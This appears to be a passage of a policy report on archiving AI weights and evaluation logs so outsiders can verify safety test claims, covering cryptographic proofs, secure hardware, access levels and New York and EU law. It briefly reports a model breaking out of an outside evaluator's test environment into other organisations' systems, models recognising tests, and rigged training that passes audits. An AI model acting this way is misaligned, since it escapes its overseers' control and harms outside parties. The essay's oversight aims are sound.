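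A trusted timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time, though the file may be older. To get one, the developer sends a hash of the file to an independent service, which signs the hash together with the time. A timestamp on the disputed analysis plan for Study 329 could have settled whether the company wrote it in time.

Timestamps don't stop a developer from writing ten plans with different danger thresholds, timestamping them all and later revealing only the one under which its model passed. Each plan's hash should therefore go into a register that allows only one plan per test and shows any replacement.

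### Hardware that signs the result

A chip can show that the model a developer tests is the same one it hashed. Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area whose memory even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip holds a secret key that it can use to sign a statement about what ran inside, which is called *attestation*.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for safety tests. The developer sends its encrypted model to the sealed area, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and test code. Neither can see the other's files. The sealed area hashes everything, runs the test and signs a statement that this model got this score on this test. The statement then goes into a public log. In the prototype, the statement gives only the total score, so for an archive, it should also include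 the hash of the full evaluation log.

The prototype ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, on Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. To fit the model in memory, the researchers compressed it to 4 bits per weight. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model, partly because of the compression. The signed score was therefore accurate for a slightly different model from the one a developer would sell.

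Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with sealed areas to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times that of an ordinary run. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that these GPUs could not yet handle work spread over several of them, although NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would. A model with a trillion weights has to be spread this way because it is too large for a single GPU.

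Outsiders also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack sealed areas. Running the test on two manufacturers' hardware would let a sceptic rely on whichever manufacturer they trust, but it would also give thieves two systems to attack for the weights. Even a perfect chip can't detect whether the developer ran the same test nine times elsewhere before asking for a signed result.

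### Proofs that keep the model secret

A *zero-knowledge proof*, which doesn't need trusted hardware, also lets a developer show that a secret model produced a given answer without revealing the weights.

Checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes about a billion multiplications of individual numbers. To check a claimed answer C, a verifier can generate a column of 1,000 random numbers, multiply it by B and then by A, and see whether multiplying the original column by C gives the same result. This takes three million multiplications. If any number in C is wrong, the results will almost certainly differ, as long as the random numbers come from a large enough range. Modern proof systems use similar but more elaborate random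 checks, and add cryptography so that the verifier never sees A, B or C.

The most capable system so far is FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced on 2 November. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which works like a hash but also supports proofs. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). Each answer then comes with a proof. On Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, one H100 chip proved about 110 tokens a second. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (Constantin, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, 2026).

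At that speed, cost is no longer a serious objection to proving short tests. Proving a test with 500 questions and 1,024 tokens for each question and answer would take 78 minutes and use less than $3 of chip time at $2 an hour. The proofs would fill about 9 gigabytes, and an ordinary computer could check them one after another in under two and a half hours.

Tests of agents differ because they involve much longer text. *Sable* (2026) points out that FlashProve works with 1,024 tokens at a time, a length at which attention is a small part of the calculation. The agent attempts that Kapoor and colleagues logged averaged about 115,000 tokens, and attention takes up a growing share of the calculation as text gets longer.

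Other systems have so far handled smaller models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured zkLLM, an older system, against an ordinary run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimated its system's speed by timing the parts separately. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster spot check, which follows one path through the calculation but reveals some of the weights to the verifier.

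| System | Weights in the model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve (Pogorelec) | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are used for each token | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of an ordinary run |
| zkLLM (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*) | 7 billion | 249 to 341 times an ordinary run |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, estimated from separate parts |
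| Spot check (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*) | 7 billion | About 6 milliseconds |

Most of these proofs apply only to a close copy of the model, because the cryptography needs exact whole numbers and commercial services use rounded decimals. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, warns that the copy and the original can give different answers when the text is long or two words are almost equally likely. Song's alternative checks random samples of the real calculation and allows for rounding. At its default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half of the words in every answer and still pass. This can catch a company secretly serving a cheaper model, but it can't verify a safety test, where changing a few words can turn a refusal into harmful instructions. Stricter settings require more computation and still leave some room for tampering.

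A correct proof can also certify a misleading test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer could engineer its training data so that a model provably scored over 99% on the auditor's questions but scored under 30% on new ones of the same kind. The protocol that Liang and colleagues propose makes this much harder because the auditor chooses the questions only after the developer has committed to its weights. If another language model marks the answers, as in HealthBench, the developer would need to prove the marking as well.

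Proofs could be most useful to an archive if developers attached them to ordinary customers' answers, because a developer couldn't then alter records that thousands of customers already had. A customer who kept an answer and its proof from 2026 could show years later whether the archived weights had produced it. Constantin notes that such proofs would also let outside evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one the public uses. *AViD Workshop 2026* calls it technically feasible and commercially useful to prove which version is running.

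### Proving what a model learned from

Proving the whole training process is far harder because it involves many more calculations. Kaizen, one of the systems that Liang and colleagues compare with theirs, took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger.

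If the archive held the training data and checkpoints, outsiders could check it without cryptography. A checker would pick two consecutive checkpoints, repeat the training from the first and see whether the result matched the second. For a $490 million run like Grok 4's, each repeat would cost about $10 million if the archive held 50 checkpoints and $49,000 if it held 10,000. But storing 10,000 checkpoints of a trillion-weight model would cost $400,000 a month at $0.02 per gigabyte, even without the extra files needed to resume training.

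In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose combining such spot checks with zero-knowledge proofs. Before training, the developer publishes a combined hash of its dataset, starting weights and model design. During training, it publishes hashes of the intermediate results. An auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer repeats each one and proves that the hashed data and weights produce the hashed results. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, not counting the proofs.

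These are estimates for a system that nobody has built. The researchers think a working version is about three years away. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts architectures, which use only some of a model's weights for each token, and many frontier models depend on both.

Random checks of training steps, like random samples of documents, are much better at finding large deceptions than small ones. If a developer used undeclared data in 1% of a million steps, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those steps. If it instead added 250 harmful documents, each in a different step, the chance would be about 7%. Even a perfect proof would show only that the model learned from the listed files, not that the developer obtained them legally or described them accurately.

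### Finding a run that nobody recorded

All these tools share a weakness that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recognise in their own design. If the developer produces every hash itself, it can invent a consistent set of records for training that never took place, or do real work without recording it. Their design therefore includes a device, installed by the auditor, that hashes the data passing between the developer's computers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise relies on devices that capture network traffic, and compares a random sample of it with records the developer committed to earlier.

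With such devices in place, a deleted test would still leave traffic that matched no log. But the devices could not detect work done inside a single machine or on computers the developer had secretly rented elsewhere. They would also be much more intrusive than depositing files, and a developer that accepted an archive might still refuse to have an auditor's equipment in its data centre.

Outside testers' records are a cheaper way to check the archive. ARC Prize runs its own tests, Epoch AI keeps some FrontierMath problems private, and SecureBio has its own record of the early GPT-6.2 Astra variant that failed. A developer can't quietly drop a bad result from a test that somebody else ran, just as a drug company can't erase a clinic's charts. An archive should collect logs directly from the testers so that the developer can't choose which ones to pass on.

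Many tests will still take place entirely within the company. For those, the archive could require a senior executive to sign a statement that the list of runs is complete. The signature wouldn't prove that the statement was true, but dozens of employees might know if it was false.

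## Using the archive without public release

Outsiders can check a result only if they can work with the archived files. The drug archives already show how to share records such as logs under controlled access. Weights are harder to share this way because a leak would do more damage and nobody could undo it.

### What a leak would give away

A leak of the blood-pressure trial's records would expose some of participant 1047's private information and might reveal some of the company's trade secrets. A leak of model weights would give whoever obtained them the working product, including any ability to help with hacking or weapons. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that many of a model's safeguards are also in the weights, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version.

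A drug company can limit the harm in advance by de-identifying its data, but model weights contain nothing like a patient's name that a developer could delete. The developer could train away a model's knowledge of viruses before depositing it, but then a checker couldn't use that copy to test a claim about how much the original model knew about viruses.

Leaked access is much less serious than leaked weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how members of a private online chat reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day it was announced in April 2026, although Anthropic had limited it to about 40 organisations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used that person's credentials. Anthropic could cancel the credentials, but if the contractor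 had held the weights and the group had copied them, Anthropic could not have cut off the group's access.

In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. An archive that lets approved researchers download weights is therefore likely to lead to their public release.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled thief would try to leave no trace and a victim might choose not to disclose the theft. The report also warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

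Attackers can also bypass a company's strongest defences. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral ran AI agents against Anthropic under a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws. In less than 12 hours the agents got in through business software from another supplier and reached meeting records, salary details and staff messages about advanced models. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reports in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that, by Anthropic's account, Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into the company's own software and never reached model weights or the code of its AI systems. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity and the company cut off access the same day.

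An archive would also need ordinary software for its contracts, applications and messages, and some of those messages would describe how it stores the weights. The intrusion is not evidence, though, that outsiders can steal Anthropic's weights.

An archive can make model weights harder to steal by using a very slow connection, which a developer with millions of customers can't do. Copying the 2,000 gigabytes of a trillion-weight model would take about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit line. A test that generates 1,000 tokens a second needs to send out only about 4 kilobytes a second, and at that speed copying the weights would take almost 16 years. A slow connection wouldn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a 2-terabyte drive, though, and it wouldn't protect small files. A 10-megabyte log full of dangerous answers could be copied over it in about 40 minutes.

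### Who should hold the weights

If the developer keeps the weights, thieves have no new copy to target. But the developer might lose or delete an embarrassing checkpoint, and a published hash could only prove that a replacement was the wrong file. The weights might also disappear if the company failed.

An escrow agent would protect against that. Businesses that depend on a supplier's software sometimes have the supplier deposit its source code with such an agent, a neutral company that releases the code if the supplier goes bankrupt. For AI, the agent could keep encrypted drives in a vault with no network connection, so a thief would have to break in physically. The agent would be fairly independent, although the developer would probably pay its fees. But nobody can test a model while it is in a vault, so someone would have to move the weights to a computing centre for each check, which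 is when they would be easiest to steal.

A government institute could both store a model and run it. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already test models before release, and a state can pay for better security than most charities or universities can. Such an institute would be independent of the developer but not of its own government, which might want to use a deposited model for spying or to avoid embarrassing an important national company. Chinese and American developers would also be very unlikely to give their weights to an agency of the other country.

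Several organisations could instead control the weights jointly. The archive would encrypt the weights and split the key so that, say, any two of the developer, a university and a government institute could reconstruct the key, but one alone would learn nothing about it. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 does this with geometry. Suppose the key is 7. The archive draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives the three holders the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A holder with only one point can draw a line through it to any height on the axis, so the point gives no clue to the key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.

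If each holder had an independent 5% chance of losing its share to thieves over ten years, thieves would have about a 0.7% chance of getting at least two shares. The same arithmetic applies to accidental loss, so the weights would also be more likely to survive. Requiring all three shares would make theft even harder, but it would give the developer a veto and let one careless holder destroy the archive by losing its share.

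These odds are too optimistic if the holders share a weakness, such as software from the same supplier. Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are stored. To run the model, the holders have to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the computer can then copy them unless the hardware prevents it.

Weights usually become less dangerous to hold as they age. DeepSeek's best public model was between two and eight months behind the leading American models, depending on who measured. Someone who stole a three-year-old model would therefore probably get something weaker than what they could download for free. The thief might still learn tricks that work on the developer's newer models, and an old model could turn out to be unusually good at something dangerous.

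Unfortunately, checking is also most valuable while a model is new and widely used. A reasonable compromise would be to leave a new model on the developer's computers, with an encrypted backup in a vault and the key split among several holders. Once public models were more capable, the archive could run its own copy.

### Using a model without taking it away

How much a checker can learn depends on the kind of access they get as well as on who holds the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify access by how far outsiders can see into the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. They propose three levels, each including everything in the one before.

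| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, including from early checkpoints and versions without safety training or filters | System prompt, outline of the training data, description of safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | See the probability of each possible next word, change how the model chooses words, and train it further | Settings used in service, detailed description of the developer's tests | At least 20 working days |
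| AL3, "white-box" | See and change the model's internal calculations | Full reports and transcripts of the developer's tests, detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

Evaluators have often had much less time than this. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Longer tests can delay a launch, but that isn't a concern with an archived model.

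Most outside testing consists of querying the model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared companies' practices in 2025. It reported that OpenAI gave some testers of GPT-5 two to three weeks and a version without safety training. Google gave testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro three to five weeks with the safety filters off. xAI allowed more than five weeks but did not name its testers. The institute found no mention of outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

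Queries are enough to re-run a test, and SecureBio found a fault in an early GPT-6.2 Astra variant with queries alone, but they are inefficient for finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" instead of "Sorry". A tester who can only read replies needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, while one who can see the model's probabilities can read off the 0.1% after one attempt.

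Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could also use those probabilities to work out trade secrets about the model's design, such as its internal dimensions. They still consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because they think significant security risks are unlikely and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain.

**Deeper access on the developer's premises.** White-box access might help show whether a model has recognised a test without saying so, which logs can't reveal. A researcher could look for a pattern in the model's internal activity during obvious tests, then see whether it also appears during the test in dispute. Researchers could also train the model further, which can bring out abilities that its safety training hides. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, quotes a comment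 arguing that auditors need the resources to simulate what a malicious person could do with stolen weights.

There is almost no record of outsiders working this way. According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators had not tried white-box access on a proprietary model as of January 2026. Later that year, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reported that many evaluators get direct access to weights for some high-stakes tests, but that these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's inspection room for training data, where visitors depended on computers that the company ran.

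A locked research environment suits logs and training data better than weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial with Dailymotion, a French video site. The company loaded records of its video recommendations onto a secure server and gave outside researchers invented data for developing their code. The researchers proposed to test whether the site's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real records, and the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos. Because they never saw the records, the company could skip a long legal review.

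This works when the checker knows exactly what to ask. Someone looking for unexpected faults in an evaluation log would have to read it, as researchers read the forms in Study 329.

**Secure hardware.** In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that most proposals for outside access protect the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's. A sealed area on a chip can protect both, including an evaluator's private test questions.

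The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic rehearsed this in 2024 with software from OpenMined. After setup, the test took less than two hours, and the hardware produced certificates showing that it had run only the code both sides had approved. But the model was GPT-2, an old public model from OpenAI, and the biology questions were also public, so neither side risked exposing anything confidential.

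In the November 2026 trial that Trask and colleagues describe, both sides had real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, tested it with the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it separately. AVERI used MLCommons prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

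In the procedure Trask and colleagues propose, one side rents a computer with a sealed area. Renting it gives that side no special power except to switch the computer off. Both sides have the sealed area produce a signed hash of its software, which they compare with the hash they expect. They then upload their files and code in encrypted form, and each reviews the other's code. Parts of the code may be blacked out if a program confirms that they use only permitted functions, none of which can send data out. The test runs once both sides have approved it. In the trial, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff judged them. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, and say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the technology.

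The trial fell short of this procedure in one respect. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's software for running the model, because it relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too long to replace. AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway.

A bigger weakness was that Google played several roles. A sealed area normally protects its users because the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to conspire to look inside. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the services that signed and verified the hardware's report. AVERI had to trust Google even though it wanted to hide its prompts from Google. The trial therefore shows more convincingly that such hardware can hide weights from testers than that it can hide questions from a developer. An archive could fix this by using another company's cloud.

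Scale is still a problem. The trial used one 80-gigabyte chip, whereas a trillion-weight model needs at least 25 of them working together. Trask and colleagues give scaling up as their next step. For the longer term, *AI Security Priorities* discusses dedicated hardware for places where today's sealed areas aren't secure enough.

### How much an outside check can prove

Deeper access supports stronger conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). In an AAL-1 audit, which lasts a few weeks, auditors query the model and take most of the developer's statements on trust. After three weeks of testing, they might report that they found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new cyberattacks. An AAL-2 audit takes months and includes grey-box access, interviews with staff, and a repeat of some of the developer's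 own tests. An AAL-3 audit lasts several years and adds white-box access to every model and the authority to look into anything. An AAL-4 audit is meant to expose deliberate deception, using unannounced inspections and several independent teams.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon.

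An archive would make part of AAL-2 much easier, because auditors could repeat old tests on the original checkpoint. It couldn't provide AAL-3 or AAL-4 by itself. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can find a company's flagship product safe and miss a riskier model that only staff use. Someone who checks only deposited models could also miss such a model.

### One request from application to publication

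Suppose a developer reports in 2027 that its new model scored 22% on a 300-question test about fixing failed virus experiments. The developer had set its danger threshold at 40%, so it releases the model. Two years later, a biologist suspects the test was badly run.

The researcher finds the entry in the archive's index, which lists the checkpoint's hash, the settings and the log. Her application is modelled on those used by the drug-trial platforms, and also states what result would show the developer was wrong. One panel reviews the science and another reviews her security arrangements. The developer has two weeks to object that the work would expose a particular secret or hazard, but the archive decides whether the objection is valid. She signs a standard contract, which avoids the months of negotiation common in medicine.

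She starts with the log, in a locked environment, because reading it doesn't require the weights. The developer marked 66 of the 300 answers correct. She notices that 80 of the wrong answers stop mid-sentence because the settings limited their length, which gives her a good reason to run the model.

The key-holders release the key to a sealed area, which confirms the checkpoint's hash. The archive's staff first repeat the test with the old settings. The model gets 63 answers right, close enough to the original result to suggest they have the right system. With a longer limit, it gets 129 right, or 43%.

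That is above the threshold, but the margin of error is 5.6 points either way, so the true figure could be below 40%. The biologist's team writes 900 more questions of the same kind, which the developer never sees. If the model gets 43% of all 1,200 right, the margin falls to 2.8 points, and even the low end of the range is just above the threshold. Three days on the chips cost $3,600 at $1,200 a day. If each new question takes an expert an hour at $100, the questions cost $90,000.

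Before anything leaves the secure system, a second specialist checks that it contains no usable instructions. The biologist takes out the scores, the settings and a description of the fault, while the answers stay in the archive for the next checker. The developer has 30 days to correct factual errors and ask for specific deletions, but it can't stop publication. Its reply appears beside her article.

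A reader still has to trust that she and the specialist judged the answers properly. A second team could judge the same stored answers without running the model again.

### How open the archive should be

People who believe that only public release allows real replication can point to how outsiders have learned about AI models. CAISI exposed the gap in DeepSeek's reported results by running new tests on public weights. Researchers found the effects of hidden markers and rounding errors by experimenting on open models, and Charnock and colleagues say that white-box methods have also proved most useful on those models. None of them had to convince a panel that their idea was sensible. A panel tends to approve questions that already look promising, so requiring its approval is a poor way to find faults that nobody suspects. Public copies would also survive the failure of any archive.

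The case for public release is strong for ordinary capabilities. It fails for claims about danger, because publishing a model to check the claim that it is below the danger threshold is safe only if that claim is true. Public weights are also not enough for full replication if the developer keeps the training data and logs private. Public release makes most sense for logs of harmless tests and for old models that freely available ones have surpassed.

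Others think any outside custody is too dangerous. An archive holding several developers' weights would be one of the most valuable targets in the world, and would probably have less money for security than any of those developers. Outside partners have already been a weak point. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude reached the internet from within, or while interacting with, the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and then broke into other organisations' systems. The security executive David Lindner said the Mythos leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and even a small yearly risk of theft adds up over 25 years.

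This is a good argument against a central vault of new models, but it doesn't rule out outside checks, since Google's weights stayed in Google's own cloud during the November trial. Developers also accept some outside custody when it suits them. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit could overlook custom weights that a developer has transferred to a data centre that a customer controls. Keeping everything in-house isn't completely safe either, since at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

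That leaves controlled access, which has a good record where developers have allowed it. Researchers corrected Study 329 without making its patients' records public, and OpenAI fixed the fault that SecureBio found before the model's release. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and people they hire to test their security. Their case for controlled access is persuasive, though some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would probably benefit from more auditing.

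Few people are qualified to do a check like the biologist's, which requires knowledge of both virology and language models, and permission to handle dangerous material. The Future of Life Institute lists Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute as testers of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so a blind spot in either group's methods could affect the results for both companies. Someone who works for several developers might also accidentally carry secrets between them. An archive could train more reviewers on open models, where mistakes do less harm.

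Reviewers may also become too friendly with the companies they check. A group that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model. Google paid its outside testers, and Google staff wrote the reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms and wait before joining a company they have audited. An archive could go further by choosing the reviewers itself and paying them from a common fund, so that no developer could reward a favourable result.

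Computing is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because re-running a short test costs much less than the experts' time. White-box work and further training cost more, and most universities could not afford them on a grant that covers only salaries. The archive could include a fixed amount of computing with each approved request.

Developers' control over publication is a more serious problem. In 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a review in which the company could remove passages. OpenAI required evaluators to get approval for publications based on pre-release tests, and it had the final say over what appeared in its system cards. Evaluators could publish freely about their own tests of the released model. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, let evaluators publish without approval once a model was released.

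Some review before publication is necessary, because an evaluator could accidentally publish instructions for making a weapon. But if a company can delete whatever it likes, readers can't tell a clean result from a censored one. An archive could limit deletions to dangerous details and genuine trade secrets, and mark where each one was made. It could also publish every approved request before the work begins, so that readers could see if a result was missing.

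A developer could still avoid the embarrassment by refusing the request. Beers and Toner note that in every use of OpenMined's system up to early 2025, the owner could turn down any question. A public list of refusals, like Vivli's, would show which developers had refused, but the biologist would still be unable to test the model.

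## Who could require deposit: regulators, funders, journals and buyers

A developer is unlikely to deposit an embarrassing log or checkpoint unless it would lose something by refusing. A drug company that refuses can lose the right to sell its drug. Regulators, journals, funders, customers and insurers could all put some pressure on AI developers, but each has something different to withhold.

### Why drug companies hand over their data

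Since 1962 a company has had to convince the FDA that a new drug works before selling it in the United States. The FDA can refuse to begin its review if data is missing. If a drug would earn $1 billion a year, each day of delay costs the company about $2.7 million in sales, so it has good reason to pay statisticians to prepare the files.

Timing matters as well as money, because the company has to submit the data before it gets approval. American regulators have had much less success with the results that sponsors are required to report to the public register after a trial ends. In the figures Fagan cites, sponsors had never reported any results for more than a third of trials.

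This power covers only the claims that a company needs the regulator to accept. The FDA did not have to approve the 2001 article on Study 329 before doctors could act on it. In the United States, AI safety claims are mostly in the same position, because no agency has to approve a model before its release.

### New York's replication clause

New York's legislature came close to requiring the kind of records a checker needs. In June 2025 it passed the RAISE Act, which applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) would have required them to record their safety tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

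This was a duty to retain records, not to deposit them, and it gave outside researchers no right to see them. The bill let the state's attorney general demand the developer's safety protocol, including its description of the testing procedure, but gave no matching right to the test results. Records that are enough to repeat a procedure may also not be enough to reproduce its result. A developer could have kept the prompts, code, settings and marking rules, deleted the checkpoint, and still complied. Even so, an accident investigator would have known that certain records had to exist and could have asked a court for them.

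The final law omits the replication clause. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the bill's whole text with California's AI safety law or else veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and its replacement on 27 March 2026. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) identifies the replacement as bill S 8828, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives the full text. The original was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, so the replication clause was formally in force for about a week before she signed the replacement.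 The replacement applies from 1 January 2027.

As first introduced, the bill required an independent audit every year, according to the text published by the New York State Senate, but this important provision was removed before the bill passed.

| | As introduced | As passed in June 2025 | As replaced in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test records | Enough detail to replicate the procedure, kept while the model is in use plus five years | Much the same | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results |
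| Unredacted documents | Safety protocol and audit report, kept for the same period | Safety protocol, kept for the same period | Anything redacted from a published document, kept for five years |
| Outside audit | Every year, with access to unredacted material | None | None, but the developer must say how far it involved outside evaluators |
| Maximum fine | 5% of the computing cost of training, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

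Under the final law, a system card that includes the required summaries is enough. The five-year duty to keep information is also easy to avoid, because it covers only what a developer removes from a published document. A developer that never writes down the details of a test therefore has no details to keep.

The fines also shrank. The first version allowed an initial fine of up to $24.5 million for a developer whose only frontier model cost $490 million to train, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The final maximum is $1 million, or about 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the threshold above which the strictest rules apply.

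MLex's headline is still right that the March law expanded some requirements. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must send a new state office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Before operating a frontier model in New York, large developers must also file a statement with that office and pay a share of its costs. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. But lawmakers could require the same filing to include a list of checkpoints, tests and hashes.

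The office might be able to do this itself, because the law lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A list of tests would arguably qualify. A demand for the weights would go far beyond the law's examples, such as information gathered after an incident, and a developer would probably challenge it in court.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and supplied much of New York's final text. It has the same revenue threshold and requires similar summaries. The main relevant difference is that California gives developers 15 days to report an incident. Neither law requires anyone to keep a complete evaluation log. Wiley's lawyers point out that New York's law conflicts with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law, which could override both states' laws.

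### Ten years of descriptions in Europe

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, require a developer to keep detailed descriptions of its model's architecture, safety tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and to give them to the European AI Office on request. The code's transparency chapter has a similar ten-year rule for documentation that covers datasets and computing, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

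The AI Office also receives an unredacted report on each model by the time it goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later in some cases. The report includes the test results and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five examples help show what a test was like, but they are a poor way to find errors. If the grader had marked one answer in ten wrongly, there would be a 59% chance that five random examples included none of the mistakes. With 50 examples, the chance of including none would be about 0.5%. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and the rule's value depends on whether it does.

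The code comes closest to requiring deposit in its glossary, where Samwald and colleagues define what makes a test reproducible. A developer can show that a test is reproducible by securely giving the AI Office enough of the test data, code and computing environment. But it does not have to hand over these files, because it can instead point to a successful peer review or the use of public testing tools.

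The European Commission's list of signatories to the code includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies that did not sign still have to obey the AI Act, which gives the Commission much stronger powers than the code does. From August 2026 the Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

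This is the closest AI equivalent to the FDA's power over drug companies, although the Commission uses it after a model goes on sale instead of before. It is less useful for an archive because inspectors can examine only what still exists. A developer could delete a checkpoint in 2028 and, in 2033, truthfully describe in detail how it had tested the deleted model. Adding the checkpoint and the full logs to the code's ten-year list would fix this, and the storage would cost very little.

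### Voluntary reviews and auditors in Washington

The US government has asked for access to frontier models without requiring it. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can invite the government to review a model for up to 30 days before release, Fortune (2026) reports. President Trump had declined to sign an order in May. He said of America's lead over China, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way".

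Agencies had until 1 August to design this voluntary process, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the White House to publish its framework. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, notes that part of the assessment is classified and that developers will receive results only "as appropriate". Outside researchers are unlikely to be able to check the government's judgement of a model if even its developer might not learn how that judgement was made.

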